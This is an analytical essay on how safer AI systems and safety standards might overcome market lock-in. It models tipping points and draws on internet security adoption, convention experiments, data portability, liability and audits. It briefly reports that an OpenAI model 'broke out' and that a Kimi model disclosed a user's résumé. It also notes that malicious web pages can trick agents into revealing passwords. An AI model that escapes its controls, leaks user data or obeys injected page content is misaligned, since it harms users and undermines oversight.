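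Still, the Abrams-Strogatz model suggests checking whether independent auditors assess outcomes under a standard. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company has a system for managing risks, but it is little evidence of how often the company's models cause harm. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, but excludes substantive outcomes from that review. Its separate external reviews of risk reports go further, because reviewers can see unredacted material and publish disagreements. However, Anthropic selects those reviewers, subject to approval by a trust that helps oversee the company. The EU's AI Office has legal powers to evaluate models itself, which is closer to the independent audits in the equations.

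### How security spread on the internet

Internet security has a longer record of organisations deciding whether to adopt a safer standard. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, modelled protocols that cost each adopter something and become more valuable as others adopt them. The first adopters can end up worse off, so a protocol that would benefit everyone may never spread.

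Internet routing has a severe form of this problem. Networks announce to one another which routes they offer, and a network can misdirect traffic by announcing a false one. Cryptographic signatures can prevent this, but a route is fully protected only if every network along it uses them. Gill, Schapira and Goldberg (2011), in *Let the Market Drive Deployment*, looked for a way to start adoption without relying on security benefits. They assumed that networks choose the secure route when two are otherwise equally good. An internet provider that adopts signatures then draws traffic and revenue away from providers that haven't, which gives those providers a reason to follow. In simulations on a map of the real internet, a small set of well-connected early adopters was enough to bring in most networks.

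In the simulations, each provider's threshold was the increase in revenue needed to justify the cost, and a provider's position in the network mattered more than the overall share of adopters. Too few providers adopted early, and by the mid-2020s hardly any networks signed their routes this way.

HTTPS, which encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, did much better. A website benefits from it immediately because browsers already support it. *HTTPS by default* (Google's Chrome team, 2025) reports that HTTPS made up 30 to 45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95 to 99% by about 2020. HTTPS was already twenty years old when this surge began, so the curve looks as if it had crossed a threshold at around 40%.

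Other causes explain the timing at least as well. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, began offering free, automated certificates to the public in December 2015, when many websites still had to buy them and install them by hand. Browsers also began to warn users about unencrypted pages. Both changes gave websites a reason to adopt HTTPS that didn't depend on how many other websites had it.

But the warnings came only after adoption had passed a threshold. In *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure* (2014), developers of Chromium, the software underlying Chrome, suggested for discussion that unencrypted sites be labelled "dubious" once more than 65% of use was secure and "non-secure" once the figure passed 75%. When Google announced in February 2018 that Chrome would mark all unencrypted pages as not secure, HTTPS covered 68% of Chrome traffic on Windows and 78% on Macs. If the warning had appeared on most pages,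 people would have learned to ignore it. Websites could switch to HTTPS however few others had done so, but Google waited until most traffic was encrypted before penalising the rest. A regulator or large customer might likewise require an AI safety standard only after most developers had shown that they could meet it.

The current move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers, shows how quickly a few companies can change a standard's share of users. The new method for agreeing on encryption keys works only if both the browser and the server support it. In March 2024 it protected about 2% of connections to Cloudflare, which carries a large part of the web's traffic. By October 2025 it protected more than half of the traffic from human users, as Westerbaan (2025) reports in *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*. Most of those users didn't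 choose the method themselves, because browser makers turned it on by default and Cloudflare had already done so on its servers.

Replacing the digital signatures that prove a website's identity is taking longer because certificate authorities, browsers and website operators all have to change. Governments have set deadlines instead of waiting for adoption to spread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish migrating by 2035, and NIST has proposed disallowing the older public-key methods after that year.

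On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, and both companies brought their own migration forward to the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their migration, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). In the model's terms, the discovery about the old standard sharply raised the new one's relative attractiveness. OpenAI's monitoring rules followed a similar shock, when its own model broke out.

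AI safeguards resemble different protocols depending on whom they protect. Safeguards against leaks and accidents are more like HTTPS, because a developer's own customers benefit as soon as it adopts them. Safeguards against misuse are closer to secure routing, because one careless developer can undo much of the protection that other developers' safeguards provide.

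## What would let a safer rival through

When browser makers turned on post-quantum encryption by default, its share of web traffic rose without users waiting for one another. Tamm and colleagues' equation has no term for such a change, because they assume that nobody switches to a language without speakers. But people can move to an AI system because of a law, a default setting, a lower price or their own trial of it. If we extend the model with a term for these independent moves, which is not in their paper, we can calculate how many people a small rival needs to gain this way.

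### People who switch whatever others do

Let h be the outside flow, the rate at which the incumbent's users switch for reasons unrelated to the rival's share. While the rival is below its threshold and the incumbent is above its own, the rival's share changes at the rate

dx/dt = h(1 − x) − (1 − γ)x

The share no longer falls to zero. It tends to h/(h + 1 − γ), and if that level is above x*, the rival crosses its threshold on the way. This happens when

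h > (1 − γ)x*/(1 − x*)

With a relative pull of 0.6 and a threshold of 20%, the outside flow, h, must be above 0.1. At the invented rates used before (6% a month to the rival and 4% back), h = 0.1 means 1% of the incumbent's users move to the rival each month. At that rate, a rival with 200 of 1,000 users would gain eight a month and lose eight, so any larger flow carries it past the threshold. At h = 0.15, or 1.5% a month, a rival that starts with 5% of users reaches the threshold in about two time units, or 20 months. The outside flow can then stop, and the rival will still grow to 60%.

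A small flow of independent switchers can therefore break a lock-in that no amount of relative pull could. The table gives the minimum flow needed, as a percentage of the incumbent's users each month.

| Rival's users who leave each month | Threshold 10% | Threshold 20% | Threshold 30% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.25% | 0.43% | 1% |
| 4% | 0.44% | 1% | 1.7% | 4% |
| 8% | 0.89% | 2% | 3.4% | 8% |

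Halving the rate at which early users leave halves the flow of new users the rival needs, so a safer system with few users should work as hard at keeping them as at finding more. In the original model, with an exponent of 1.31 and the same pull of 0.6, a flow of about 0.1% a month is enough, because the rival's share attracts a few people even when it is small.

A flow of 1.1% a month, just above the minimum, would take nearly four years to raise the rival from 5% to 20%. A single push requires fewer people to switch, if somebody can organise it. Moving 150 people at once takes the rival to its threshold, whereas the flow of 1.5% a month requires about 260 people to switch over 20 months, because about 110 go back in the meantime.

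The equation also assumes that every user of the incumbent might switch independently. If only 15% of people would ever do so, they cannot lift the rival to 20%, however quickly they switch. The incumbent may also gain users independently. If another 1% of the rival's users left each month because the incumbent came installed on their new phones, the rival would need 1.25% of the incumbent's users to switch independently each month instead of 1%.

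Such switchers do exist in AI. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), from the Data Transfer Initiative, which works on moving personal data between services, describes people choosing AI services for their values and in quick reaction to the news. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But Lindy switched because of price, and a news story usually produces a burst of switching rather than 20 months of it. A purchasing rule that required a safety test would last longer and would favour the safer system.

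### A larger start

A rival can also start above the threshold in one part of the market. Suppose 1,000 users form two equal groups, and nine in ten of each user's contacts are in the same group as that user. With a threshold of 20%, the rival would need 200 users if they were spread evenly, but only 112 if they were all in one group. It would then grow to 60% of that group and stop, because only 6% of the other group's contacts would be with the rival's users. If six in ten contacts were in the same group, the rival would need 167 users to start, but the second group would follow once half of the first had switched. A closed community, such as hospital software developers, is easier to win than an open one but less useful for reaching everyone else.

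*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) provides the best experimental evidence on how large a start a rival needs. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired the members of a group at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both people typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing money if they didn't. Once everyone in a group used the same name, the researchers added people instructed to always use the same alternative name.

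In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. Where the minority made up 25 to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it, and where it made up 31%, all of them were. Two of the groups differed by one committed person, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra person.

The names were equally good and cost nothing to change, so the formula derived earlier from users' costs would put the tipping point at 50%. The observed tipping point was lower because people judged from the few partners they had met. If a quarter of a group is committed to the new name and everyone remembers 12 rounds, about 1.4% of the others will by chance have met the new name in most of those rounds, compared with 0.4% if a fifth is committed. People who have mostly met the new name start using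 it, so everyone else meets it more often.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value. Their experiment rewarded only agreement, so it is a better guide to a technical standard that developers must share than to a chatbot. Even for a standard, a quarter of the market is a lot of people to recruit if none of them can ever use the incumbent.

AI agents that interact with one another could settle on their own standards, and their tipping points vary far more. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with 24 or 48 copies of one language model. Randomly paired agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. Each agent remembered only its last three or five rounds. Single copies with no memory showed no clear preference between the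 letters, but groups agreed on M more often than on Q. The researchers then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other.

| Model | Copies | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

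Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned Q without any committed agents. If agents come to choose between data formats or security protocols, a safer one could spread from a single adopter or fail even with 40% of agents using it, depending on a group preference that testing agents individually would not reveal. These models are now old, and letters have no drawbacks or risks, so the percentages will not carry over to real protocols today. Running the same experiment with current agents and two real protocols would be cheap.

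### Cheaper switching

In the earlier cost example, the network effect was worth $100 a year, the switching cost was $30 and the rival's quality lead was worth $20. The table changes one or two of these quantities at a time.

| Change | Rival grows above | Rival shrinks below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 25% |
| Switching costs $10 in both directions | 45% | 35% |
| Moving to the rival costs $10, going back $30 | 45% | 25% |
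| Users see a lead of $40 | 45% | 15% |
| Network effect falls to $50 | 60% | Never shrinks |
| Switching costs $10 and network effect falls to $5 | Any share | Never shrinks |

Cheaper switching lets a rival with 50% of users take the rest of the market, but it makes a rival with 30% lose all its users, whom it would have kept if leaving cost $30. A rival with 5% loses all its users either way. Even if switching were free, a rival would need more than 40% of users to take the whole market, so lower switching costs mainly help rivals that are already large.

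A one-way tool avoids the drawback, and AI companies have a reason to build such tools for themselves. *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* (Shanklin, July 2026) describes an import feature in Claude that makes switching simple for people who know where to look. But incumbents can build import tools too. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Google and Meta let users import chat files from other services, while Claude accepts a summary of what the old assistant remembers.

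The law guarantees less than these tools offer. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people a right to receive their personal data in a machine-readable form and to have one company send it directly to another. DTI notes that most services now offer a download but that direct transfer remains rare. The right covers data that people provided or that a service observed, but not what the system inferred or generated, according to *Can You Get Your Data Out of an AI Tool?* (2026), a post on the blog The AI Downside. An assistant's profile of its user, which may take a day to rebuild elsewhere, is largely inferred.

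Other rules do not cover chatbots. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones, and campaigners have asked the European Commission to bring chatbots under the act. Utah's Digital Choice Act requires social media companies to let users move their data to other services.

Companies are also working on shared formats. DTI's *AI & Data Portability* describes one it has published for chat histories. In the open letter *Interoperable Context* (2026), OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion support common formats for instructions, documents and "skills", which are reusable directions for an agent, but accept that conversation histories and memories may stay private to each service. These formats would help a company move hundreds of instructions to a safer model but would do little for an individual whose main loss is their chat history. Privacy is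 a fair reason for the exception, though the exception also benefits OpenAI, which has a very large number of users' histories.

Shared formats can weaken the network effect as well as the switching cost. If a tool built for one assistant works with every other, having more users no longer gives the incumbent's users better tools. This matters most to a small rival. In the table, halving the network effect stops a rival with 5% of the market from shrinking, and nearly removing both the network effect and the switching cost lets it grow from any share. Weakening the network effect alone raises the share a rival needs before it can grow from 55% to 60%, because a rival with most of the market then offers less to offset the $30 switching cost.

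### Agents that do the moving

AI agents could do much of this work without any agreement between companies. If agents can operate websites made for people, as Marro and Torr argue, a company cannot stop users from leaving by refusing to offer an export button. They cite WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, in which the best agents' success rate rose from about 9% in 2023 to 72% in January 2026, compared with 78% for people. An agent could copy a user's saved instructions to a new assistant, reconnect the calendar and check that everything works. For a developer, it could rewrite prompts for the new model and run the old tests on them.

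Many companies' terms of service forbid automated access, and Marro and Torr report that platforms have begun to take countermeasures. Agents also create new risks, since a malicious web page can trick them into revealing passwords. DTI describes people giving the agent program OpenClaw access to their files and login details, and calls the practice "wildly insecure". A user who moved to a safer assistant this way could lose more privacy in the move than the new assistant would protect.

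Agents also make it easier to switch back, so they have the same double effect as anything else that makes switching easier. They may help a small rival more by overcoming habit than by making switching easier. Someone could tell an agent to compare several assistants on their own tasks every month and to move if another did better. The agent's choice would not depend on market share, so its moves would add to the outside flow, h. At a threshold of 20%, the rival would need 1% of the incumbent's users to move this way each month. But if the comparison measured speed and price but not safety, the flow would go to whichever system was faster and cheaper.

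### Safety that buyers can see

A larger visible lead helps a rival of any size. In the table, raising the lead from $20 to $40 takes ten percentage points off the share a rival needs to grow, as cheaper switching does, and also lowers the share below which the rival shrinks. A safer system may already have much of this lead without buyers being able to see it.

Testing can reveal differences that no user could detect. A tester would need to run about 470,000 tasks on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in the earlier example (one dangerous mistake in 10,000 tasks against one in 20,000) at the usual 5% significance level. That is 470 years of use for someone who gives an assistant 1,000 tasks a year, but a laboratory could automate the tests, or use fewer tasks by choosing risky ones. It would have to repeat them whenever either company released a new model.

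Some public comparisons already exist. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a ranking of models by child safety and a counter-terrorism test of more than 130 models, three in five of which failed. It argues that such results help only if people can act on them, and raises the concern that people who switch assistants will lose everything the old one knows about them.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a White House plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the plan as self-regulation. These audits would raise a safer system's visible lead only if buyers could compare the results. If every company just announced that it had passed, the audits might reassure people about the incumbent without helping the rival.

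Better information would also help only up to a point, because users in that example bear only a fifth of the harm. Even if testing showed them exactly how much safer the rival was, they would value the extra safety at $10 a year, which only offsets the $10 they lose because the rival is slower.

Liability would change the prices users pay. If developers had to pay for all the damage, at $1,000 a mistake, and passed the cost on to their customers, the incumbent's price would rise by $100 a year and the rival's by $50. The rival would then have a $40 lead, even if users knew nothing about mistake rates. If victims could prove only half of the harm, the price gap would shrink from $50 to $25, which would still more than cover the cost of the delay.

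Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, make the general case for such rules. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling much faster than the cost of checking the result, so companies profit by deploying unchecked systems and letting others bear the risk. They want liability rules strong enough that safe deployment "is not outcompeted by reckless deployment", and expect companies to compete by guaranteeing and insuring what their agents do. The argument is theoretical, and courts would have to decide who caused each harm.

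Insurance could help the incumbent at first. Insurers set prices from past results, and a safer rival with 5% of users would have fewer of them, so it might pay more for cover until it had built up a record. Catalini and colleagues expect network effects in "trusted outcomes", which would favour companies with many verified results. Public test data would reduce that advantage, because a new system could show its safety before it had many customers.

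### When the incumbent is the safer one

The threshold equation doesn't depend on which option is safer. If the established system is the safer one, the threshold protects it from a less safe rival that is cheaper, faster or more willing to answer dangerous requests. If these qualities gave the rival a relative pull of 0.8 and it had 5% of users, it would die out under a threshold of 20% but replace the safer system in the original model, which has no threshold.

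An outside flow works equally well for a less safe rival, and a discount may be easier to organise than a safety campaign. Users can move quickly where switching is easy. Taboga reports that on the marketplace OpenRouter, the share of tokens going to closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, although use of those models grew nearly fortyfold. Taboga also mentions safety problems at one challenger, Moonshot AI, which acknowledged that its Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous. An earlier Kimi model disclosed a user's résumé to a stranger. The figures show that a low barrier lets people leave for reasons unrelated to safety, but not that users moved to less safe systems, because Taboga doesn't compare these problems with failures at the US laboratories.

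Data portability and migration by agents help any rival that users find attractive. Liability and purchasing rules that require a safety test help only a safer rival, though they would also protect an incumbent that was already safe. Portability can also carry such a condition. DTI's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) includes the principle that services should check each other's security and privacy practices before transferring a user's data. An incumbent could abuse these checks to turn away competitors, which is a good reason to have a third party decide. DTI is testing a registry that vets data recipients on behalf of several companies.

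A high threshold can be desirable for safety standards. If nearly all developers followed a strict standard and each would relax only after several others had, one defector could not lead the rest to relax too. If OpenAI's framework let the company relax its safeguards only in response to several careless competitors, instead of one, a strict standard would be harder to undermine, though OpenAI would also be at a disadvantage for longer.

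A safe incumbent may not stay safe. The older cryptography that protects the internet looked secure for decades, and it helped keep weaker substitutes out that browsers, servers and certificate authorities all had to change together. AI models have now found weaknesses in some of that cryptography, and the same need for coordination slows the move to something better.
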